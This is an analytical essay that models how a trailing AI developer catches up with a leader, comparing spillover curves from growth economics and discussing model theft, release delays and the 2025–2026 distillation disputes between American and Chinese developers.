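Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the mid-1970s. As the theory predicts, research spending responded more to the relevance of basic science than to that of applied science, which they consider easier to absorb. The evidence that leaks can raise spending is weaker. They examined four industries separately and found the effect in two, chemicals and electrical equipment, where it narrowly missed statistical significance under one of their methods. They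 also measured leaks only indirectly, by asking research managers how well patents, secrecy and head starts protected new products.

Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that a developer may not be able to stay out of the race and copy the winner later. They argue that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, which they call lockout. The firm no longer understands which new developments matter, and the background it would need becomes more expensive to acquire. Hiring experts helps only up to a point, because newcomers take time to learn how the firm's own systems work. The faster the field moves, the more staff a firm needs to keep up.

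### Three catch-up curves

The proportional rule, which sets spillover equal to δG, has no such limit. A follower whose rival is a thousand times better closes the same fraction of the gap each month as one whose rival is 10% better. Growth economists have used three other curves to study how countries catch up. All three match the proportional rule when the gap is small but differ greatly when it is large.

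Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why educated people adopt new methods sooner, with American farmers as their main example. They began with a fixed lag that shrinks with education. But they thought it unreasonable for the lag to be the same however profitable the unused methods were, so they proposed a second model. Writing A for the technology in use and T for the best available,

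dA/dt = δ(T − A),

where δ rises with education. Dividing by A gives the growth rate. If T is the leader's software level and A the follower's, T/A is e^G, so

spillover = δ(e^G − 1).

This rule closes a fixed fraction of the gap in software itself, whereas the proportional rule closes a fixed fraction of the gap in log software. Suppose δ is 10% a month and the leader's software is 100 times as good as the follower's. In a month, the follower closes about a tenth of the gap, which takes it from a hundredth of the leader's level to about a tenth. The further behind the follower is, the more the spillover speeds it up, so it can never keep falling further behind indefinitely.

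Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a 2005 handbook chapter, add the follower's own research and compare this curve with a logistic one:

spillover = δ(1 − e^(−G)).

Logistic spillover never exceeds δ, however far ahead the leader is. Benhabib and Spiegel relate the two shapes to the cost of copying. A follower copies the easiest ideas first, so each new idea costs more to copy as the follower catches up. If the cost falls towards zero for a follower far enough behind, catch-up behaves much as Nelson and Phelps assumed. If copying even the easiest idea has some minimum cost, the curve can be logistic. The second assumption seems more realistic for AI, since a developer must write code and run tests to make even a well-known method work in its own system.

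The economist Bart Verspagen went further in 1991 with a curve that rises and then falls. As Wamae (2006), in *Why Technological Spillovers elude Developing Countries*, sets it out, the gap determines how much there is to learn, and an exponential term determines how much of that the follower can learn:

spillover = δG·e^(−G/μ).

Here μ is the follower's learning capability, which depends on factors such as education and infrastructure. It is different from the μ in RAND's model. Spillover peaks when G equals μ. If μ is 1, this happens when the leader's software is 2.7 times as good as the follower's, and a follower further behind than that learns less.

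The table shows how many doublings a year the follower would gain from spillover. From here on, rates are yearly, and δ is 1.2 (10% a month), close to Gan's value. For Verspagen's curve, μ is 1.

| Leader's software relative to the follower's | Nelson–Phelps | Proportional | Logistic | Verspagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 16 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
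| 100 times | 171 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 0.08 |

The curves are hard to tell apart using only observations of developers within 10% of each other, but at a hundredfold gap the highest figure is about 2,000 times the lowest.

### When the leader is better equipped

The choice of curve matters even without any self-improvement feedback. Take a follower whose own research runs at half the leader's pace, and let k be zero. Under the Nelson–Phelps and proportional curves, spillover keeps rising with the gap until it makes up the difference in pace, so the lead always settles somewhere. Under the logistic curve, spillover can't exceed δ. The lead therefore settles only if

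follower's own research + δ > leader's pace.

Verspagen's curve is even stricter, because it peaks at δμ/e, about 0.44 a year here. The next table shows where the leader's advantage settles as research speeds up for both developers.

| Time for the leader's software to double | Nelson–Phelps | Proportional | Logistic | Verspagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
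| 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | grows without limit |
| 3 months | 2.2 times | 3.2 times | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 1.5 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | grows without limit | grows without limit |

In the top row, the figure for Verspagen's curve holds only if the leader starts less than 6.5 times ahead. Beyond that, the follower learns too little to keep up, and the lead grows.

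A follower can keep pace for years and then fall behind simply because everyone's research has sped up. It keeps improving, but under Verspagen's curve its progress eventually comes almost entirely from its own research rather than the leader's new discoveries. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) finds a similar split in a model of developing countries. Depending on policy and starting conditions, a country either keeps pace with the technological frontier or stagnates at a level that doesn't depend on it.

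Under the logistic condition, Gan's weak follower is also at risk of falling further and further behind. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, and its δ is about 1.27 a year. With logistic spillover, the gap would keep growing if the leader's software improved more than about fourfold a year, and current estimates of that rate mostly run from threefold to tenfold. The comparison is rough because Gan's index doesn't measure ratios of software levels. Still, a follower that depends so heavily on spillover can stay close only if it keeps absorbing more as the gap widens.

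### What the records of countries show

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the curves on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They compared each country's growth in productivity with its years of schooling and its distance behind the United States, the leader. To let the data choose the curve, they used a formula that covers three of the four:

spillover = δ(1 − e^(−σG))/σ.

The formula gives the Nelson–Phelps curve when σ is −1, the logistic curve when σ is 1, and the proportional rule as σ approaches zero.

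Their estimates of σ run from 0.8 to 3.2, depending on which other variables they included and how they measured schooling. They conclude that the data favour the logistic curve. The evidence against Nelson and Phelps's curve, where σ is −1, is fairly good, since −1 lies more than two standard errors below the estimate in all ten versions where they let σ vary. But zero, the value for the proportional rule that Gan and RAND use, lies within two standard errors of the estimate in all ten, so the data can't reliably distinguish that rule from a logistic curve.

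Benhabib and Spiegel also calculated how much schooling a country needed in 1960 to gain on the United States. In their preferred version, the threshold was an average of 1.78 years among people over 25, and 27 countries were below it. Over the next 35 years, 22 of those countries fell further behind, while 44 of the other 57 gained ground. This comparison is partly circular because they estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth, and they say it isn't a formal test. The threshold also ranges from 1.3 to 2.75 years across versions.

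The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold, although it had risen to 1.95 years. The threshold rose because Americans had become better educated, which in the model makes the leader innovate faster and harder to keep up with. A country can get above the threshold by investing in its ability to learn, but the faster the leader innovates, the more of that ability it needs.

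Later work by Verspagen on the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests that catching up now takes more effort. A member country's own research now seems crucial for absorbing foreign technology, not only for pushing the frontier forward. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's account.

All this evidence comes from whole economies over decades, and the gaps between them are small compared with those an intelligence explosion could produce. The widest gap in Benhabib and Spiegel's data for 1960 is a factor of about 11, between the United States and Tanzania. At that gap, the proportional rule already predicts more than two and a half times as much spillover as the logistic curve. Applying any curve to wider gaps means extrapolating beyond the data.

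### Adding self-improvement feedback

For two equally equipped developers, feedback adds about κG to the growth of the gap, so

dG/dt = κG − spillover.

Under the proportional rule, both terms grow in proportion to G, so the outcome depends only on whether κ or δ is larger, whatever the size of the lead. With the other curves, the outcome can also depend on how large the lead is.

Under the Nelson–Phelps curve, e^G − 1 is always larger than G. If κ is below δ, every lead vanishes. If κ is above δ, a small lead grows, but the pull on the follower grows faster and eventually stops it. The lead settles where

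(e^G − 1)/G = κ/δ.

With κ at 2.4, the right side is 2 and G is 1.26, so the leader's software levels off at about 3.5 times as good as the follower's. A larger lead would shrink back to that level. Even if κ were ten times δ, the leader's software would level off at only 37 times as good.

Under the logistic curve, 1 − e^(−G) is always smaller than G. If κ is above δ, every lead grows. If κ is below δ, small leads vanish, but there is a threshold at which feedback overtakes the flattening spillover:

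(1 − e^(−G))/G = κ/δ.

When κ is 0.6, the right side is 0.5 and G is 1.59. A leader less than about 4.9 times ahead loses its lead, but if it is further ahead, its lead grows without limit. Under the proportional rule, the two developers would converge in both cases.

Verspagen's curve has a threshold too, and it takes a simpler form. Setting κG equal to δG·e^(−G/μ) and cancelling G gives

threshold = (δ/κ)^μ,

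as a ratio of software levels. With κ at 0.6 and μ at 1, the threshold is 2 times. A follower with a μ of 2 could fall 4 times behind and still catch up, and one with a μ of 0.5 only 1.4 times.

The next table extends these results to other values of κ. The second column shows how much research must speed up to produce each value, if k is 0.05 and software doubled every three months before the speed-up.

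| κ, per year | Speed-up | Nelson–Phelps | Proportional | Logistic | Verspagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2-fold | all leads vanish | all leads vanish | leads above 50 times grow | leads above 4 times grow |
| 0.6 | 4.3-fold | all leads vanish | all leads vanish | leads above 4.9 times grow | leads above 2 times grow |
| 0.9 | 6.5-fold | all leads vanish | all leads vanish | leads above 1.8 times grow | leads above 1.3 times grow |
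| 2.4 | 17-fold | lead settles at 3.5 times | all leads grow | all leads grow | all leads grow |

These figures are based on feedback exactly proportional to the gap, which overstates feedback for large leads. Under the full own-research law with k = 0.05, the logistic thresholds rise from 4.9 to 5.5 and from 50 to about 80, and the Nelson–Phelps ceiling falls from 3.5 to 3.3.

At Forethought's median eightfold speed-up, κ is 1.1, just below δ. Once both developers have automated their research, a fourfold lead would at first shrink by three doublings a year under the Nelson–Phelps curve and by a fifth of a doubling a year under the proportional rule. It would at first grow by about one doubling a year under the logistic curve and by one and a half under Verspagen's.

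The thresholds also move, so a follower that is catching up when research starts to accelerate may later fall behind. Near a threshold, feedback and spillover almost cancel, so the lead changes slowly. With κ at 0.6 and logistic spillover, a fourfold lead shrinks by only about 7% a year. But under the own-research law, κ rises as research accelerates, and the threshold falls from 4.9 to 4 within about seven weeks. The lead has barely shrunk by then, so the threshold drops below it and the lead starts to grow. Ten months from the start, κ reaches δ and every lead grows.

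### Absorption that depends on the follower's own research

The parameters δ and μ stand for different things at an AI developer than in a national economy. How much the follower can absorb may depend on its compute, because its researchers have to test what they copy, and on its staff, who have to understand it. Increasingly, it may also depend on the AI systems that do its research, and therefore on how good its software already is.

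Start with the follower's research effort. If absorption requires research, as in Cohen and Levinthal's model, δ has to fall when research does. In the simplest version, it falls in proportion. The table shows the steady lag both ways, with δ at 13% a month when the follower's research runs at a fifth of the leader's pace:

| Follower's own research relative to the leader's | Steady lag if δ is fixed | Steady lag if δ is proportional to own research |
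|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 0.2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 6.8 months | 13.5 months |
| 0.06 | 7.1 months | 23.5 months |
| 0 | 7.5 months | grows without limit |

Chip restrictions are much more effective in the last column. Halving the follower's research speed is enough for a 12-month lead, the lower end of the range Anthropic thinks policy could secure, and cutting it by 70% nearly reaches the upper end, 24 months. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, these slowdowns would require cutting the follower's compute by about three quarters and nine tenths, respectively.

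Strict proportionality is an extreme assumption. A large developer may already have all the background it needs to follow the leader's work, in which case losing some researchers would barely reduce how much it absorbs. The true effect probably lies between the two columns.

The same change roughly doubles the effect of small cuts in the follower's research on catch-up time. In Gan's calibration, a 10% cut would then also reduce δ by 10%, and add about 1.2 months to catch-up time instead of 0.6.

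Copying and discovery also compete for the same people and chips. Benhabib and Spiegel point out that under the Nelson–Phelps curve, a follower may do best to put everyone on copying while it is far behind and switch everyone to its own research once it is close. Under Verspagen's curve, a follower too far behind to understand the leader's work is also better off doing its own research. So if a trailing developer invests heavily in original research, a government can't tell from that alone whether the developer has nearly caught up or has given up on copying.

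Staff are harder to model because they move. Wamae assumes that skilled people emigrate faster the wider the technology gap is, so falling behind reduces the ability to catch up. Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* cites a study of education spending and growth in American states that attributes nearly 40% of the total effect to skilled people moving to more advanced states. If AI researchers prefer to work where the best models and the most chips are, a follower would lose some of its absorptive capacity in the same way. This would matter less once AI systems do the research, because they don't leave to join another developer.

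### Absorption that improves with the follower's AI

If AI systems do the copying, δ should rise with the follower's software level. Suppose it rises as the power m of that level, and let δ_L be the catch-up rate that the follower would have if its AI were as good as the leader's. Then

spillover = δ_L·G·e^(−mG).

This is Verspagen's curve with μ = 1/m. The follower learns less when it is far behind because its AI is worse at learning. But δ_L is no longer constant and rises as the leader's AI improves.

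Under Forethought's median parameters, each doubling of software lets the same chips do about 23% more research (λα is 0.3), but progress speeds up by only about 3.5% (k is 0.05) because new discoveries also get harder to find. This suggests that m is 0.05 if ideas get harder to copy as quickly as they get harder to discover, and 0.3 if they don't get harder to copy at all.

With either value of m, the follower's copying slows only gradually as the leader pulls ahead. When the leader's software is 100 times as good, the follower copies at 79% of δ_L if m is 0.05 and at 25% if m is 0.3. If κ is half of δ_L, a lead grows once it passes a threshold of about 10 times when m is 0.3, or about a million times when m is 0.05. The threshold of 2 times in the earlier example requires an m of 1, which makes the rate of copying proportional to the quality of the AI doing it.

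Faster research can help the follower here. With m at 0.3, the follower's catch-up rate δ rises by 23% each time its software doubles, while κ rises by only 3.5% each time the leader's does. If the follower's software doubles at least once for every six doublings of the leader's, δ grows at least as fast as κ. The lead then need not switch from shrinking to growing, as it does when δ is fixed.

However, this assumes that both developers have automated their research. If only the leader has, κ jumps at once while people still do the follower's copying. At the median eightfold speed-up, a follower with a δ of 3% a month would fall behind until it had automated too. The follower is then most at risk in the months between the leader's automation and its own, and a delay in automating could set it back more than a poor ability to copy afterwards.

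### Methods that only work at a large scale

The catch-up rate could also fall as AI advances. Some methods help only in very large training runs, so a follower with too few chips for such runs gains little from knowing about them. If much algorithmic progress is like this, as some evidence suggests, the leader's software could be far better than the follower's at the leader's scale but only slightly better at the follower's scale.

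Suppose that half of the leader's progress works at any scale and the other half works only with as much compute as the leader had when it made the discovery. The leader's software doubles every six months, the follower's own research runs at a fifth of that pace, and δ is 13% a month. If the follower puts both its own research and its copying into methods that work at any scale, the leader's advantage in these methods settles at about 1.3 times. The leader's advantage in the other methods doubles every year if the follower's compute doesn't grow. After three years, the leader is 8 times ahead in those methods and about 10 times ahead overall.

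Dividing the follower's monthly spillover by the whole gap would then give a catch-up rate of 1.5%, down from 13% at the start. The follower would still copy everything it could use as quickly as before, but it would lack the chips to use more. Better spies or more open publication therefore wouldn't help it.

The outcome is different if the follower's compute grows. Suppose the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute and both double every six months. The follower then reaches the leader's present scale in a year, and any methods it has learned in the meantime start to work. The leader's advantage from large-scale methods settles at one year's worth, a factor of 2, which brings its total advantage to a factor of about 2.6. Stopping the growth of the follower's compute would therefore turn a stable lead into a growing one, even if every method leaked.

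## Stolen models and released models

Under the spillover rules described so far, knowledge reaches the follower gradually. But a thief can take a whole AI model at once, and a customer can use one as soon as the leader puts it on sale.

### Leaks at random dates

The simplest model of theft moves the follower to the leader's level at random dates, on average h times a month. Suppose the gap grows at a steady rate g between leaks. Each leak removes the whole gap, so leaks remove an average of h times the gap per month:

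d(average gap)/dt = g − h × (average gap).

This is proportional catch-up with h in place of δ, so the average gap settles at g/h. If the gap grows by 0.05 a month and there is one leak a year on average, h is 1/12 per month and the average gap is 0.6, which makes the leader's software 1.8 times as good as the follower's.

Single histories look quite different from the average. Under proportional catch-up, the gap comes to rest at 0.6 and stays there. With random leaks, it climbs until the next leak, drops to zero and starts climbing again. Its size depends only on how long ago the last leak happened, which gives

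chance that the gap exceeds x = e^(−hx/g).

Half the time, the gap is below 0.42 (a factor of 1.5). One time in ten, it exceeds about 1.4 (a factor of 4).

Self-improvement feedback makes the large gaps much larger. If the gap grows at g + κG between leaks, then

chance that the gap exceeds x = (1 + κx/g)^(−h/κ).

This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme gaps are far more common than in the exponential case. The average is g/(h − κ), and it grows without limit once κ reaches h. With the same g and h as before:

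| Feedback κ, per month | Long-run average gap | Leader's advantage, exceeded half the time | Leader's advantage, exceeded one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 4.2% (half of h) | 1.2 | 1.6 times | 13 times |
| 8.3% (equal to h) | infinite | 1.8 times | 220 times |

In the last row, the leader would pull away forever under a proportional rule with the same average. But with random leaks, the follower draws level about once a year, and the leader is less than twice as good half the time. The average lead is infinite only because of rare, long stretches without a leak.

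Leaks can also be partial. If each leak closes a share f of the gap, the average gap behaves as if the catch-up rate δ were h × f. Gan's catch-up rate of 10.6% a month could therefore represent either a steady flow of knowledge or one complete leak about every nine months on average. Without feedback, the standard deviation of the gap is √(f/(2 − f)) times its average. That is 23% of the average if each leak closes a tenth of the gap, and 100% if each leak closes all of it.

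The spread of outcomes matters because the race to automate AI research happens only once. In the earlier example, the leader automates six months before the follower and ends up with software 65,000 times as good. With one leak a year on average, there is a 61% chance of no leak in those six months, and the leader then gets its full advantage. If there is a leak, the follower has automated researchers too, and with equal compute the two stay level from then on. The average gap is 6.7 in natural log units, a factor of about 800, but neither case produces a gap of that size.

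Economists use similar jumps in models of step-by-step innovation. In Philippe Aghion and co-authors' (2001) version, two firms are a whole number of steps apart, and the follower moves up at random dates through research or imitation. Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit (2012) use such a model to study patents, and their follower can close the whole gap at once when a patent lapses. Unlike the random-leak model above, these models let firms choose how much research to do, so the rate of leaks also affects the leader's research effort.

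### What a stolen model transfers

Modelling theft as a jump to the leader's software level probably overstates what the follower gains, because that level covers both the finished model and the methods for making one. The obvious thing to steal is the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. With the weights and enough chips, the follower can run the leader's model as it likes, but it doesn't get the training code, the data, the lessons from failed experiments or the leader's half-finished next model.

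The own-research law can be split to keep the two apart:

da_F/dt = b_F·e^(λα·M − β·a_F).

Here M is the level of the AI that does the research, which determines how much research gets done, and a_F is the level of the follower's own methods, which determines how hard the next discovery is. When a developer uses its own AI, M equals a_F and the formula reduces to the own-research law.

In this example, AI does all the research and the leader's software doubles every three months. With Forethought's median parameters, a follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and steals the leader's current model needs about five months to work out the methods behind it, compared with six if it had stolen nothing. The saving is small because λα is only 0.3, so an AI that is four times as good does about 1.5 times as much research.

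Stealing the leader's weights brings the follower's best model level with the leader's on the day of the theft. But by the time the follower can build an equally good model itself, the follower is five months behind again. Theft therefore does little for the follower's long-run position unless it is repeated.

This may understate what the follower gains. It can train its own models on the stolen model's answers, and a capable model may be unusually useful for working out how its makers built it. A thief who also takes the training code and data comes much closer to a full jump. In AI 2027, the theft leaves DeepCent two months behind. For some purposes, such as a cyberattack, the finished model is all the thief needs.

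### Building on the leader's latest product

Parker Whitfill argues that fast followers could build on a leader's models without stealing them. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. If it then sells access to GPT-8, a rival could use that model to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models. Whitfill offers this as a reason to doubt that self-improving AI would lock in the current leader's advantage.

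How well this works depends on the release delay, d, which is the number of months between the leader finishing a model and rivals being able to use it. The follower does its research with its own model or with the leader's model of d months ago, whichever is better:

M = the larger of a_F and a_L(t − d).

If the two developers have the same fixed compute, the follower's lag can't stay above d. A follower further behind than that is using a better AI than the leader had at the same stage, so it gets through the stage faster and the lag shrinks. Once the lag has fallen to d, the leader's product is no better than the follower's own model, so the lag stays at d.

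A follower with less compute settles further back, at the point where better researchers make up for having fewer chips. Let s again be its research speed relative to the leader's at equal capability. Its lag is steady when

leader's progress between τ and d months ago = ln(1/s)/(λα).

For a follower at half speed, with λα at 0.3, the right side is 2.3, or a factor of 10. Without the leader's product, this follower's lag would keep growing. With it, the lag levels off, as the table shows for two speeds of research (ignoring any further acceleration):

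| Release delay | Lag, if software doubles every 3 months | Leader's advantage | Lag, if software doubles every 11 days | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 10 times | 1.3 months | 10 times |
| 1 month | 11 months | 13 times | 2.3 months | 64 times |
| 3 months | 13 months | 20 times | 4.3 months | 2,600 times |
| 6 months | 16 months | 40 times | 7.3 months | 660,000 times |

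Withholding models makes little difference at the slower speed, but at the faster speed each month of delay multiplies the leader's advantage by about six. A leader therefore has the strongest reason to withhold its best models when they would help a rival most, though it gives up the revenue from selling them. It could also sell a weaker model, or sell too little computing time for anyone to run a large research programme.

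In these equations, a follower with the same compute as the leader never overtakes it, because the follower still has to discover every method itself. Whitfill's conclusion requires a stronger assumption, that GPT-8 can supply whatever its user needs to know to build GPT-9. Under that assumption, the follower starts where the leader stood when it finished GPT-8, but d months later.

Suppose each generation takes the leader six months. A follower that skipped two generations could spend three generations' budget on the next one. If, as Gan assumes, tripling its compute makes its research √3 times as fast, the follower needs three and a half months to build that generation. It finishes GPT-9 first only if the leader started selling GPT-8 within two and a half months of finishing it. So even on the assumption most favourable to the follower, the leader can stay ahead by delaying release for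 a fairly short time.

### Capability that rivals can't see

Withholding a model also hides how good it is, which can make it harder for rivals to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from a pause to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. If the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. In one version of their model, a new capability earns money, adds risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay.

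Suppose both firms are keeping to the speed of safety research. A firm that cheats can go at full speed until its rival notices, and by then it has a lead of

delay × (full speed − speed of safety research).

It keeps this lead, because the rival can only match its speed. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat.

If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however short the delay is. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain restraint with any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for the cheater. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint holds only if the delay is below some limit. For example, suppose safety research runs at half of full speed, the rate of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, and the profit and discount rates are those in one of the paper's illustrations. The intermediate range is then a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1, and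 raising the rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long.

The cheater's lead is permanent only because the model has no spillover. If the rival could use the cheater's product for its own research, the lead would shrink after release and the cheater would gain less by cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before release, for instance through outside evaluators such as METR. This would separate two delays that usually go together. Rivals would learn early how capable a model is, which encourages restraint, but they would still have to wait to use it.

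### Training on a rival's outputs

Whitfill also asked whether a leader could use legal or technical means to stop its model from helping competitors. Disclosures from 2025 and 2026 only partly answer this, because they mostly concern distillation, which a competitor can do without giving the leader's model any research to do.

Developers have weak legal protection against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems, but distillation itself isn't illegal, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) points out. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of OpenAI data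 as early as 2024.

The most detailed report from a developer is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Lawfare, Google reported a smaller attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models.

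These numbers are large for training one model on another's answers. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models. MiniMax's exchanges with Claude numbered about 2,600 times those 5,000 answers. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how much better the resulting models became, so it can't be converted into a catch-up rate.

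Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to copy its models, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The follower added little delay of its own, so when it could start copying depended mainly on the leader's release date.

The US government made similar accusations. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, according to MeriTalk, the FBI and two other security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The agencies added that this happened "likely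 with Chinese government awareness" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

The Chinese government rejects these accusations. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and its foreign ministry called the September advisory unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry instead called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. Beijing had already made the reverse accusation in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). If that accusation is true, knowledge also flows from follower to leader.

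Four of the companies named in September did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press. The clearest reply came in July, after Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for its own Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, answered that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to do its research, distillation and training in 15 days, which Xia joked would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

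Xia's dates are doubtful, however. WinBuzzer (2026) dates Fable 5's public launch to 11 June, which would give Moonshot at least 34 days. That still seems too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough to give a nearly finished model a final round of training on Fable's answers. The timing therefore counts against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out distillation.

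It is also unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A follower that only copies the leader's models can never get ahead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China is in this position: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." But Anthropic claims that Chinese developers also use American models as tools for their own AI research, which is the channel in Whitfill's argument.

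Technical barriers seem to work better than legal ones, but they have drawbacks. Anthropic first altered Fable 5's answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and the company apologised. It now openly sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as WinBuzzer reported, though a visible barrier is easier to probe. In the model above, sending these requests to an older model amounts to a longer release delay that applies only to suspected rivals.

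Some evidence suggests that such safeguards slow followers down. Z.AI missed its November 2026 release date for its next flagship model, partly because of better defences against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

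When several developers are near the frontier, no single leader controls the release delay. If the best developer withholds its models for six months, but another developer two months behind sells its own immediately, the follower's effective delay is only two months.

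## Six spillover rules run from the same starting point

The examples so far have used different numbers for different rules, so their results are hard to compare. This section runs all six rules from the same starting point to show how much of a forecast comes from the rule alone. The figures below are original calculations, not results from published papers.

The leader's software improves by 0.1 natural-log units a month, so it doubles about every seven months. The follower starts six months behind, a gap of 0.6, which means the leader's software is 1.8 times as good. The follower also improves by 0.1 a month at first, with 0.05 from its own research and 0.05 from spillover. Compute is constant and k is zero, which removes self-improvement feedback, so any change in the gap comes from the spillover rule.

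Each rule then has one unknown number, and the starting point determines it:

| Rule | Spillover per month | Value that fits the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | whatever keeps the follower τ months behind | τ = 6 months |
| Leaked share | θ × leader's pace | θ = 0.5 |
| Proportional | δG | δ = 0.0833 |
| Nelson–Phelps | δ(e^G − 1) | δ = 0.0608 |
| Logistic | δ(1 − e^(−G)) | δ = 0.1108 |
| Verspagen | δG·e^(−G) | δ = 0.1518 |

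For the Nelson–Phelps curve, e^0.6 − 1 is 0.822, and 0.0608 × 0.822 gives the required 0.05. Verspagen's curve also has a parameter μ for the follower's learning capability, which is set to 1 here.

As long as nothing changes, all six races look the same, and no one could tell which rule was at work even from perfect records of both developers' software. Benhabib and Spiegel similarly see no prior reason to prefer either the Nelson–Phelps curve or the logistic one, though the two formulas, which look much alike, can lead to very different growth paths.

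Wamae explains that Verspagen's curve, one of the six spillover rules, has two resting points, one stable and one unstable. In this race the stable one is the starting gap, and the unstable one is where the leader's software is 4.7 times as good as the follower's. If a setback pushed the follower further behind than that, it would keep falling behind even if research never sped up.

### Research speeds up and spillover doesn't

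Suppose automation makes both developers' own research four times as fast on the same day, and the fitted values in the table don't change. The leader then advances at 0.4 a month, and the follower's own research advances at 0.2. The next table shows how many times better the leader's software is at later dates.

| Rule | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | In the long run | Long-run lag |
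|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 months |
| Leaked share | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 months |
| Proportional | 3.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 11 | 6 months |
| Nelson–Phelps | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 months |
| Logistic | 4.0 | 7.7 | 25 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| Verspagen | 4.4 | 11 | 101 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

In the Nelson–Phelps row, the leader outpaces the follower's own research by 0.2 a month, so the gap stops growing only when spillover reaches 0.2, four times its starting value. That requires e^G − 1 to rise from 0.822 to 3.29. The leader's software is then 4.29 times as good as the follower's, and G is 1.46. At a pace of 0.4 a month, that is a lag of 3.6 months. Nelson and Phelps derived the same relationship for a follower with no research of its own, whose shortfall, as a percentage of its own level, rises in proportion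 to the leader's pace.

In the logistic row, spillover would also have to reach 0.2 for the follower to match the leader's pace, but it can't exceed 0.1108 however large the lead. The follower's pace therefore never rises above 0.2 + 0.1108 = 0.3108, so the leader gains at least 0.089 a month and its advantage eventually doubles about every eight months. Under Verspagen's curve, spillover peaks at 0.056 and then fades, so the advantage eventually doubles every three and a half months.

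After six months, the four rules that depend on the gap produce similar gaps, from 3.3 to 4.4 times, although one has almost stopped growing and two will grow forever. A forecaster with only six months of data after automation would probably struggle to tell the rules apart, since nobody measures software levels precisely.

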